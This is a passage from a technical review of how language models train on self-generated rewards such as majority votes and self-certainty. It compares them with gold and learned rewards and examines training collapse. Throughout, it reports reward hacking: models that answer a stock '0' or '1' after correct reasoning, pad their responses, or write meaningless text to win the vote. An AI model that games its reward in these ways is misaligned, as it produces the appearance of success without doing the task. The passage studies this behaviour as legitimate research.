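Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ prompts has a wrong majority answer. Let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical lengths of the sideways error and of the gold gradient for one prompt, and let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be their coherences, which are roughly the average cosines between different prompts. Then

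$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

With an error rate of 30%, equal lengths and a gold coherence of 0.022, the formula gives these values for the misdirection:

| | 256 prompts | 4,096 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent errors ($\rho_e=0$) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Errors as coherent as the gold signal ($\rho_e=0.022$) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The misdirection caused by incoherent errors shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, while that caused by coherent errors falls only toward a minimum, here 0.30. At 4,096 prompts, incoherent errors on 60% of prompts would cause less misdirection (0.08) than coherent errors on 10% (0.10).

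On Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured a gold coherence of 0.022 for prompts with a correct majority answer and 0.0066 for prompts with a wrong one. The coherence of the vote's errors was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for a reward drawn at random. These values are too small to distinguish from zero. Under the assumptions above, even a true value of 0.0003 would leave a floor of only about 0.035.

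Random mistakes in the labels are the simplest incoherent errors. If each gold reward $r$ flips between 0 and 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)G_{\text{gold}}$. At a flip rate of 30%, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its length.

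### How other rewards compare

Wilson and colleagues then applied several rewards to the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One compares each answer with the answer from a single randomly chosen rollout. Another picks the answer with the highest combined self-certainty. A third starts from gold rewards and flips some of them based on length, so the longest right responses count as wrong and the shortest wrong ones count as right.

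| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Noise-corrected cosine with gold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 (0.989 to 1.006) |
| Gold with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 (0.969 to 1.059) |
| Gold with flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 (0.249 to 0.323) |
| Match with one random rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 (0.942 to 0.989) |
| Match with the most self-certain answer | 23.3% | 0.975 (0.955 to 0.984) |
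| Learned reward model | n/a | 0.982 (0.974 to 0.991) |
| Self-certainty, controlled for length | n/a | 0.969 (0.955 to 0.971) |
| Self-certainty | n/a | 0.902 |
| Response length | n/a | −0.415 (−0.458 to −0.399) |

Random flips and flips made by the length rule are the clearest evidence for the role of coherence. Both change 20.4% of the rewards, but the length rule favours short responses on every prompt, so its errors add up. When the length rule flipped about 30% of the rewards, the cosine fell to −0.129 and the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction, while random flips at that rate left the update's direction intact.

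The gap between voting and the learned reward model is only 0.015, and the two intervals overlap. A cosine of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, half the angle between the vote and gold updates in a single batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. Wilson and colleagues tested one reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, with one policy, before any training. Their result is consistent with voting being slightly better but is weak evidence about reward models in general.

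Self-certainty varied more from model to model. On Qwen2.5-7B, correcting for length raised its cosine with gold from 0.536 to 0.959. On the two Llama models, the same correction lowered the cosine, from 0.855 to 0.786 on the smaller one and from 0.883 to 0.756 on the larger. The Llama models were also the only instruction-tuned models in the comparison, so the difference could come from the model family or the tuning. Wilson and colleagues did not test a self-judging reward.

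Coherence alone does not determine how close a reward's update is to the gold update. The reward model's errors are more coherent than the 20% length-rule flips (0.054 versus 0.043), yet its update is far closer to gold. The formula also includes the size of the errors, which for continuous scores depends partly on the scale of the reward. The practical test is therefore to measure the cosine directly, which requires gold answers.

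Part of the agreement between voting and gold may have little to do with correct answers. At the first step of gold training, only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses contained an answer that the program could read. Gold rewards and votes both give 0 to unreadable responses, so both push the model towards readable answers on every prompt. This could also help to explain why the reward for matching one random rollout reaches 0.961. That reward does carry some information about correctness, though, because common answers are right more often than rare ones. Wilson and colleagues did not include a reward for readable answers alone, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

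### What happened over 20 steps of training

Similar updates at the start do not guarantee similar results, because training changes the model and the mistakes it makes. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point, once with gold rewards and once with majority votes. Both runs used the same 256 prompts at each step, 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The runs lasted 26 steps, and most of the comparisons stop at step 20.

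The errors remained incoherent throughout. At step 20 of the vote run, the vote delivered 98% of the gold component, and misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24. At step 10, however, misdirection was 0.62. Gold updates from different prompts also agreed poorly at that step, and their agreement dropped in the same way in a second vote run with a different random seed. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for it.

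They also checked whether training corrected wrong majority answers. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of these (19.7%) had the right one, while only 3 of the 68 initially right majorities had become wrong. Majorities can also differ by chance between two sets of answers from the same trained model. In a test of this, 4 of 55 wrong majorities (7.3%) became right.

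The training set contained one of the 134 problems word for word and two close matches, and leaving those three out made no real difference. The repairs must therefore have come mostly from updates on other problems. Some repairs may reflect better formatting, since the share of readable answers in the gold run rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. Better formatting would also carry over from one problem to another, but it would not mean the model had become better at mathematics.

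Training on gold rewards still produced the better model. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on gold rewards. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold rewards. Training on votes achieved about 90% of the gold-reward improvement in single answers but only a quarter of the improvement in the majority answer. This is close to what one would expect from the sharpening theorem, even though the individual updates were so similar.

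The gap was already present at step 10. On the hardest problems, majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers averaged 59.0% across two gold runs and 54.1% across two vote runs. Wilson and colleagues call the difference comparable to the variation between runs, but runs with the same reward differed by at most one point on this measure. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not clearly close the gap, although it should have helped if misdirection were the cause.

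These runs also do not reproduce the size of the improvement that Wilson and colleagues set out to explain. The accuracy of the majority answer rose by 2.5 points in their vote run, compared with 18.8 points in Zuo and colleagues' experiment. On the hardest problems, single answers were right 37.4% of the time after training, well below the initial vote's 50.3%.

Zuo and colleagues used a different model and trained on the test questions, so their numbers are unlikely to be identical. Formatting may also contribute to the difference. When they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its accuracy on the easiest MATH-500 problems rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model had done worse on these problems than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%). Many of its early failures were therefore probably failures to finish or to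 state an answer clearly.

The vote run showed early signs of trouble. The gap between the vote reward and actual accuracy on the training prompts grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the gold run it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. The vote-trained model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, but Wilson and colleagues did not study that period in detail.

### Whether the errors build up

Errors that cancel within each batch could still accumulate if every step contains the same small error. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors from steps 3 to 11 and found an average cosine of 0.030 between steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The summed error grew slightly faster than a random walk. Its length grew as $T^{0.594}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, compared with an exponent of 0.540 (95% interval 0.522 to 0.576) when they gave each step's error a random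 sign to remove any common direction.

The coherence of the errors matters more in a longer run. By the same rule for adding vectors, a coherence of 0.030 begins to dominate after about 33 steps, and Wilson and colleagues measured only nine. After 1,000 steps, the total error would be between five and six times as long as it would be without any coherence. The gold signal would grow even faster because its coherence is higher. If both coherences stayed constant, the error would therefore shrink relative to the signal, and these numbers would not explain the late collapse that other researchers observe. Collapse would require the errors to become larger or more coherent, or the useful signal to weaken.

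Using old labels made the update worse. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues scored the vote-trained model's responses against the untrained model's majority answers. Although these labels were almost as accurate as current votes (33% of prompts labelled correctly, against 35%), they delivered only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98% for current votes, and misdirection rose from 0.24 to 0.29.

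### Single prompts and whole batches

The prompt-by-prompt theory assumes that the reward on a prompt determines how the model's output on that prompt changes. Wilson and colleagues measured how far this holds in a batch of 64 to 128 prompts. In the two Qwen3 models, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output. These percentages understate the gradient's influence because the measure grows with the square of the step's length. In a related test, a step ten times as long changed the output about a hundred times as much. A share of 0.18% therefore corresponds to a step about 4% as long as the whole batch's.

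Even so, the other prompts have more influence on the update. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. The combined vote update would still have raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate.

When a model trains on a single prompt, no other prompts can outweigh a wrong reward. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in its existing answer, as the sharpening theory predicts.

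But in a second experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, again one problem at a time. The model's answers to two problems it had not trained on still went from wrong to right. Updates can therefore help on other problems even when the reward is wrong and the batch contains one prompt. They attribute this to sharpening on problems where the model's confidence happened to match correctness.

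The sharpening theory thus best fits long training on a few prompts, while cancellation fits a small number of updates on large, varied batches. Zuo and colleagues' experiments lie somewhere between the two, with 10 passes over the 500 questions in MATH-500 and 80 over the 30 questions in AIME 2024. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same prompts or when a model holds the same misconception across many questions. A stock answer such as "0" that began to win votes on many hard prompts would be an example of the second case, but nothing like it appeared in the coherence measurements up to step 20.

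### Evidence from training on wrong labels

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and likewise concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where the calculation above predicts an update in the right direction at 40% of its normal length. Training can evidently fail even when the average update points in the right direction.

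Wrong votes are also not random, because they come from the model's own mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* includes a study that used a model's wrong answers as labels. With every label wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 ended 9.0 points lower than with clean labels, and the gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on noisy labels showed signs of collapse on AIME after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean labels kept improving. Five modified training algorithms did no better than GRPO on the noisy data. The comparison with voting is imperfect, because votes change as the model learns and labels in a dataset do not. Still, Wilson and colleagues' runs were far shorter than 400 steps, so they could not have shown damage that appears so late.

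Some exploits are also too rare at first to affect an early gradient much, even if they do serious damage later. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi deliberately rewarded wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean reward, whereas moderate random noise only delayed learning. They report that the damage depended on how often the word appeared at the start and how much advantage it brought. The cosines of 0.982 for the learned reward model and 0.997 for the vote therefore cannot rule out a flaw that is rare at first but would grow during training.

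## Experiments that compare self-generated rewards with learned reward models

To find exploits that appear only later in training, researchers need runs that use the same model, prompts and algorithm and differ only in the reward. Two studies have made such comparisons, between frozen and updated certainty scores and between majority votes and correct answers. Neither also trained a policy on a learned reward model, so both lack the most direct test of the claim. Many published gains come from Qwen models, some of which improve even when the reward is random.

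### Self-certainty from a frozen and an updated model

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy on self-certainty, a score computed from token probabilities. These probabilities came from the current policy in one run and from a frozen copy of the starting model in the other. Each update used 224 responses.

Around update 100, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to append another, already solved problem to its answer. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed, while the run with the current scorer remained stable. The self-certainty formula rewards this kind of padding.

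The frozen copy's errors stay fixed, a weakness it shares with learned reward models. But nobody had trained it to recognise good answers, and its score still measured certainty. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of freezing the scorer. A good reward model might have failed later or in a different way.

A frozen scorer always gives the same text the same score. If it scores a padded response above an ordinary one at update 1, it will still do so at update 1,000, and training can keep pushing towards padding. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse a simpler case, in which a fixed proxy picks the best of $n$ sampled responses. They prove that, as $n$ grows, the expected true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, but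 it can also improve steadily, so a fixed scorer does not necessarily fail.

If the scorer is updated during training, padding's scoring advantage changes. It shrinks if ordinary solutions become more predictable and score higher. It can also grow, because padding that the policy writes often becomes more predictable and scores higher too. The formula doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

Updating the scorer during training also makes the reward curve hard to interpret, because the measure changes along with the responses. Zhao and colleagues found that average self-certainty rose under gold rewards too, so a rise alone is not evidence of hacking. They also found that correct answers on MATH-500 still scored higher than wrong ones, and that the separation was clearer after training on the current model's self-certainty than after training on gold rewards.

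Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their appendix contains a counterexample. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at the very start of training under the current scorer. The model already tended to solve the given problem and then move on to an unrelated one before training, and training strengthened this behaviour. A simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem stabilised the run. The learning rate alone could determine the result, since the model got worse after a short improvement at $3\times10^{-6}$ but not at $1\times10^{-6}$.

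Other certainty rewards failed even though the current policy computed them, so the scorer was updated throughout training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on negative entropy, and after a few updates it produced the same character whatever the prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, over two passes through the data, negative entropy reached about the same peak accuracy as self-certainty, but its accuracy then declined steadily while accuracy with self-certainty held steady. Rewarding the log-probability of the whole output made responses very short, and averaging it over tokens made them too long. These exploits are predictable from the reward formulas.

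The evidence for stability also comes from short training runs. Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted 58 updates for the two smallest models and 117 for the larger ones. However, each update on the two smallest models used 896 responses, four times as many as in the frozen-scorer experiment.

### Majority votes and correct answers

Developers of reasoning models had practical reasons to avoid learned reward models before self-generated rewards became popular. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model with rules that check answers. Zhao and colleagues write that learned reward models are fragile because a policy can hack them, and that retraining them is expensive. Liu and colleagues add that during reinforcement learning, a policy may severely hack reward models that score each reasoning step, and that rewarding the final outcome can work better.

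These concerns explain the interest in votes but don't show that votes are safer. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing whether they are. Its method starts with 500 math problems, has the model write more, and rewards the most common answer among 16 rollouts. To isolate the effect of the reward, Fang, Liu and colleagues also removed the problem-writing step and trained on all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, once with rewards based on votes and once with rewards based on correct answers.

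The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in their experiment and in Zhao and colleagues' runs on other models.

| Experiment | Model | Before | Gold | Vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.6% | 49.7% | 49.8% | n/a |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.2% | 74.8% | 75.4% | n/a |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.2% | 47.6% |
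| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.4% | n/a | 37.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | n/a | 75.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 75.8% | n/a | 77.0% |

Training with rewards from voting matched or beat training with gold rewards in nine of Fang and colleagues' ten comparisons, which covered two models and five mathematics tests. Most of the differences were below one point, while the standard error of a single accuracy figure on a 500-question test is about two points. The instruction-tuned models also had little to gain on MATH-500, even from correct answers. Voting therefore did no visible harm over one pass through the data, but these runs can't establish how much better or worse it is than a gold reward. A learned reward model might have looked equally harmless.

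Fang and colleagues trained a reward model but used it only to score a fixed set of responses. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500, the cosine similarity between each method's rewards and the gold rewards was 0.75 for votes, 0.65 for an entropy-based reward, 0.17 for self-judging and 0.01 for the reward model.

Fang and colleagues' reward model is very weak. Its failure to recognise correct mathematics is unsurprising, because they built it with Constitutional AI, a method designed to make models less harmful. The reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested gave an update almost parallel to the gold update. Although one cosine compares rewards and the other compares gradients, the contrast suggests that the result of comparing a reward model with voting would depend heavily on which reward model is used.

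Self-judging also did badly in training. Fang and colleagues had each model score its own answers on a five-point scale, then trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Over three rounds, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.6% to 32.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 74.2% to 71.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

This comparison changes both the algorithm and the reward, because the voting runs did not train on pairs. Fang and colleagues also tested a method that uses correct answers to pick its pairs. It also ended below the starting point, at 42.5% on Llama and 72.8% on Qwen. Training on pairs might therefore account for about 5 of the 15 points that Llama lost under self-judging.

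### A vote that the policy learned to exploit

Fang and colleagues normally keep only problems whose most common answer appears in 20% to 80% of the rollouts. When they removed this filter, the vote reward kept rising, but accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply after about 100 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended at 11.6% on MATH-500, and its accuracy on a set of elementary word problems fell from 84.6% to 1.5%.

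The model had learned to end its responses with the answer 0. In one example, it correctly converted a point to the polar coordinates $(3, \pi/2)$ and then gave 0 as its final answer. Shafayat et al. and Zhang et al. had warned of this stock answer. Updating the labels did not prevent the exploit because the vote always used the current policy's answers.

Fang and colleagues attribute the reward hacking to problems that are too hard for the model to answer consistently. The filter removes many of these problems because it sets a minimum share of rollouts that must agree on the most common answer. If that answer appears in only three of 16 rollouts, its share is 19%, which is below the minimum. A stock answer can most easily become the most common one when so few rollouts agree.

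The training algorithm, Reinforce++, may also have helped the stock answer to spread. A unanimous vote produces no update under GRPO, but it can under Reinforce++, which compares each rollout with every rollout in the batch. If the average vote reward in a batch is 0.75, each rollout on a unanimous prompt has an advantage of about +0.58, before any KL penalty, and the update makes the shared answer even more likely. Fang and colleagues' formula for Reinforce++ gives unanimous prompts zero advantage only if every prompt in the batch is unanimous, although they write that such prompts give zero advantage under both algorithms. The filter's upper limit, which removes prompts with more than 80% agreement, would therefore matter more with Reinforce++ than with GRPO.

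With a simple filter added to voting, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. After six rounds of 7,500 self-written problems, or about 2,800 steps, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 52.0%, close to its best result of 52.7%. In the same setting, voting alone was exploitable within about 100 steps.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Higher accuracy after training does not always mean that the reward was informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for gold rewards. An earlier version of the paper also reported gains of 27.1 points for majority voting, 24.1 for rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 for rewarding only the format.

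On these figures, random rewards produced almost four-fifths of the gain from voting. This weakens the best-known evidence for voting, because Zuo and colleagues got their large rise on the same test with the same model. Their votes may still have been informative, but we can't tell how much of the rise came from them without a random-reward run under the same settings.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of responses can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fifth. A token at 5% reaches this ceiling at 6%, but a token at 90% can't reach its ceiling of 108%. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but clipping blocks upward pushes mainly on rare tokens, so habits that are already common tend to become more common. One such habit in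 Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing code without running it, whose frequency rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), published the following month, attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also repeats the training on newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random and incorrect rewards produced little or unstable change, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen models to retrieve stored answers.

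Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Some researchers argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter, and that stronger models improve because random rewards harm them less. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens. Both trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The quality of the responses therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something the model had learned beforehand must have affected how it responded to the updates.

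Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards severely degraded Qwen2.5-3B's performance, so random updates can't explain the improvement they saw from self-certainty on the same model. In an artificial sequence task, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts, and that using them on a broad range of prompts raises entropy and destroys existing abilities.

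Replications on other model families show smaller but more credible gains. Shao and colleagues report that spurious rewards often fail to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Zhao and colleagues found that votes and self-certainty gave gains of about 4 points on Llama and 7 on OLMo, although they did not run a random-reward control on either. On medical questions, Fang and colleagues raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MedQA score from 53.4% to 56.9% with votes and self-written problems, and to 57.2% with correct answers.

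Contamination and formatting can inflate a gain, but they weaken the evidence of hacking much less, because they don't explain why a model works out the right answer and then writes 0.

### What a sound comparison needs

Experiments need to measure the starting model's accuracy as carefully as the trained model's. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including three on confidence rewards, and found that most had underestimated how well the models did before training. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the original under a proper evaluation. Better prompts, answer parsing, sampling temperatures and length limits could have produced the same apparent improvement without training.

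Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this effect could be large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.3% before training, Qwen2.5-7B 55.3% and Qwen3-14B 48.0%. Larger models are unlikely to be worse at simple arithmetic, so much of the later improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected way. The gains in the table above call for similar caution, because the two groups' starting figures for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct differ by 4 points, more than either group gained from voting.

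A sound experiment would include runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, use several model families, and test on questions written after the models' training data was collected. It would tune the learning rate equally carefully for each reward, since a poor choice can make training collapse even when the reward is workable. It would also need to continue well beyond 100 updates, where both the frozen certainty score and the unfiltered vote failed.

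Experiments also need variants of the reward model because votes, unlike a typical reward model, come from the policy and change with it. An experimenter could separate the effects of these two differences by testing current votes, votes fixed at the start, a frozen reward model, and a reward model retrained on the policy's latest responses. A test by He and colleagues suggests that fixed votes do badly on new questions. If a retrained reward model protected against reward hacking as well as current votes did, the protection would come from updating the reward, and generating it from the policy would only lower the cost.

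## Long training runs on questions with checkable answers

Several groups have trained models for more than 100 updates on mathematics, science and programming problems whose answers they could check. Many also trained the same model on gold rewards, which shows whether long training alone would have damaged it.

### Voting on three sets of mathematics problems

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on DAPO (17,398 problems, mostly from a competition training site), the 12,000 training problems of MATH, and 919 past AIME problems. On each set, they trained one policy with rewards from votes and another with gold rewards. Every update used 16 prompts with 32 rollouts each. Their algorithm, RLOO, subtracts from each rollout's reward the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt, so the reward contributes nothing to the update when the vote is unanimous, as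 under GRPO. They measured accuracy on three held-out competition sets.

On MATH and the AIME problems, voting did about as well as gold rewards. On DAPO, accuracy also rose together in the two runs at first, but the vote run peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at roughly double the model's starting accuracy and 75% of the gold run's final accuracy. The vote run then lost most of that gain, while the gold run kept improving.

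One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so the decline began around the middle of the first pass, when the model was still training on new problems. Repeated training on the same prompts therefore can't explain the decline. The AIME run made ten passes through 919 problems, which takes only about 570 updates. Accuracy on DAPO peaked at roughly that point, so the AIME run may have ended too early to collapse.

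The evidence on MATH is unclear. Shafayat and colleagues mention a noticeable collapse after more than two passes through the data, or 1,500 updates, but the appendix they refer to reports only gains similar to those from gold rewards. When they repeated the experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pre-training, training with voting again collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH, with mixed results on the AIME problems.

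On DAPO, accuracy fell at the same time as the vote reward suddenly jumped and KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. After 1,200 updates, the model answered 1 to every prompt and surrounded the answer with unrelated words. For example, its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

This result resolves a question that the sharpening theorem left open. Majority stability must have failed, and since many of the affected prompts were new to the model, the stock answer must have spread through the shared parameters. The collapse was sudden, which also fits a reward that favours a trick answer only once it is common. The text probably became meaningless because the words before the answer no longer affect the reward once 1 wins every vote.

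### Five rewards on the same model

He and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. Early in training, vote rewards matched or beat gold rewards on three competition sets. The vote reward then kept rising while held-out accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with gold both fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised policies against learned reward models.

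To test whether poor settings had caused the collapse, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards. Nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed at about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of rewards that come from the model alone. Their tuning experiments support a narrower claim, since they used one small model and one training set. However, in their main experiments, the two groups trained three Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the full DAPO set, and all three collapsed.

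The rewards failed in different ways. Under majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass. Under the other three rewards, the model learned exploits that the reward formulas favour. It gave very short responses when rewarded for the probability of the whole output. It filled its responses with repeated text under the two rewards based on average entropy, one computed from the whole next-token distribution and the other from only the chosen tokens.

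The good result for self-certainty covers a short period, since one pass takes only about 250 updates if 1,000 updates make four passes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues found that training with self-certainty as the reward collapsed in every setting they tried. On mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty but remained stable when the reward came from votes. Their training sets contained 1,024 problems, so the model had seen each one about 12 times by the time it collapsed.

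### A collapse from the inside

Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 updates, or about 31 passes through the data. They show two of its responses from update 846.

In one problem, the model must find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. It correctly multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 g per mole and gets 68.4 g, but then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it must find the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque $\tau_0$ against a resistance of $k\omega$. It derives the correct speed, $\tau_0/k$, and again answers 0. Every rollout gives the same answer, so each earns the full reward of 1.

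The model can evidently still solve these problems, but it has learned that the result of its reasoning doesn't affect its reward. A reader has to compare the reasoning with the final answers to identify the problem, because the reasoning looks normal by itself and the answers alone suggest that the model has lost its knowledge of science.

Three groups have found a stock answer of this kind. Fang and colleagues saw Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 0 under Reinforce++, Shafayat and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 1 under RLOO, and Rahman and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-3B answer 0 under GRPO. The exploit therefore doesn't require the extra push that Reinforce++ can give to unanimous answers, since RLOO and GRPO lack it.

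Removing impossible problems did not prevent the exploit either. Before training, Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept only problems that the model solved at least once and failed at least once. This filtering used gold answers, so their vote runs had slightly more supervision than a label-free run would.

### Certainty rewards on programming problems

Majority voting is hard to apply to programming because two correct programs can look completely different, and counting votes requires recognising that they are equivalent. Certainty rewards avoid this problem because they score each response separately. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 6,753 competition programming problems. The rewards were self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability, and the average gap between the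 probabilities of the two most likely tokens. A fifth run used gold rewards from test cases.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is small, writes long solutions, and had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. The table shows how its responses had changed after 100 updates, just short of one pass through the data.

| Measure | Early in training | After 100 updates on test cases | After 100 updates on certainty rewards |
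|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | about 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Average uncertainty about each chosen token | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

Responses may shrink because long reasoning contains many points where the model is unsure how to continue, and cutting them raises the four rewards, which are all averages over tokens. This is likelier than the incentive for brevity that Jin and colleagues propose, because a shorter response doesn't automatically have a higher average. In a similar account that He and colleagues cite, training on certainty suppresses the uncertain linking words that support reasoning. The drop in reasoning words fits this explanation. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two of the same rewards mainly caused repetition, so the exploit seems to depend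 on the starting model as well as the reward formula.

At first, certainty rewards looked competitive with test cases. With negative token entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, while the run on test cases reached 15.4% after 100. This difference means little on a test of 279 problems. Part of the early gain may also come from more responses finishing within the 8,192-token limit, since they initially averaged 7,300 tokens. When Jin and colleagues doubled the limit and compared the models after 80 updates, the one trained on test cases solved 17.9% of the problems, and the best two trained on certainty solved 14.7% and 14.0%. Self-certainty did worst in the longer run, where accuracy fell to 9.3% after 200 updates.

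Zhao and colleagues found that, on mathematics, training on self-certainty separated the scores of right and wrong answers more clearly than training on gold answers did. Jin and colleagues found the opposite on code, where 105 updates of training on certainty raised the scores of both right and wrong programs and left the two groups overlapping more than training on test cases did. The two studies used different models, subjects and settings, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

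Jin and colleagues then tested whether gold rewards could repair the damage. They took models at several stages of training on self-certainty and gave each another 40 updates on test cases. A model that had spent 50 updates on self-certainty reached 15.1%, about the same as one trained on test cases from the start (15.4%). Models that had spent 80 and 105 updates on self-certainty reached only 12.5% and 12.0%, respectively.

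They conclude that gold training can't undo a late collapse, but their results for other rewards are less clear. After 105 updates on negative token entropy, the model recovered to 14.8% and was still improving. With the reward based on the two most likely tokens, it recovered to 14.2%. A longer repair phase might have closed the remaining gap. But starting with a certainty reward never clearly improved final accuracy, so at best it reduced the number of updates that needed test cases.

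### Damage beyond the training task

A collapsed model may lose abilities it wasn't being trained on. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training on programming problems with certainty rewards also harmed performance in mathematics. With the reward based on the two most likely tokens, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between updates 80 and 105, a loss of five problems out of 30.

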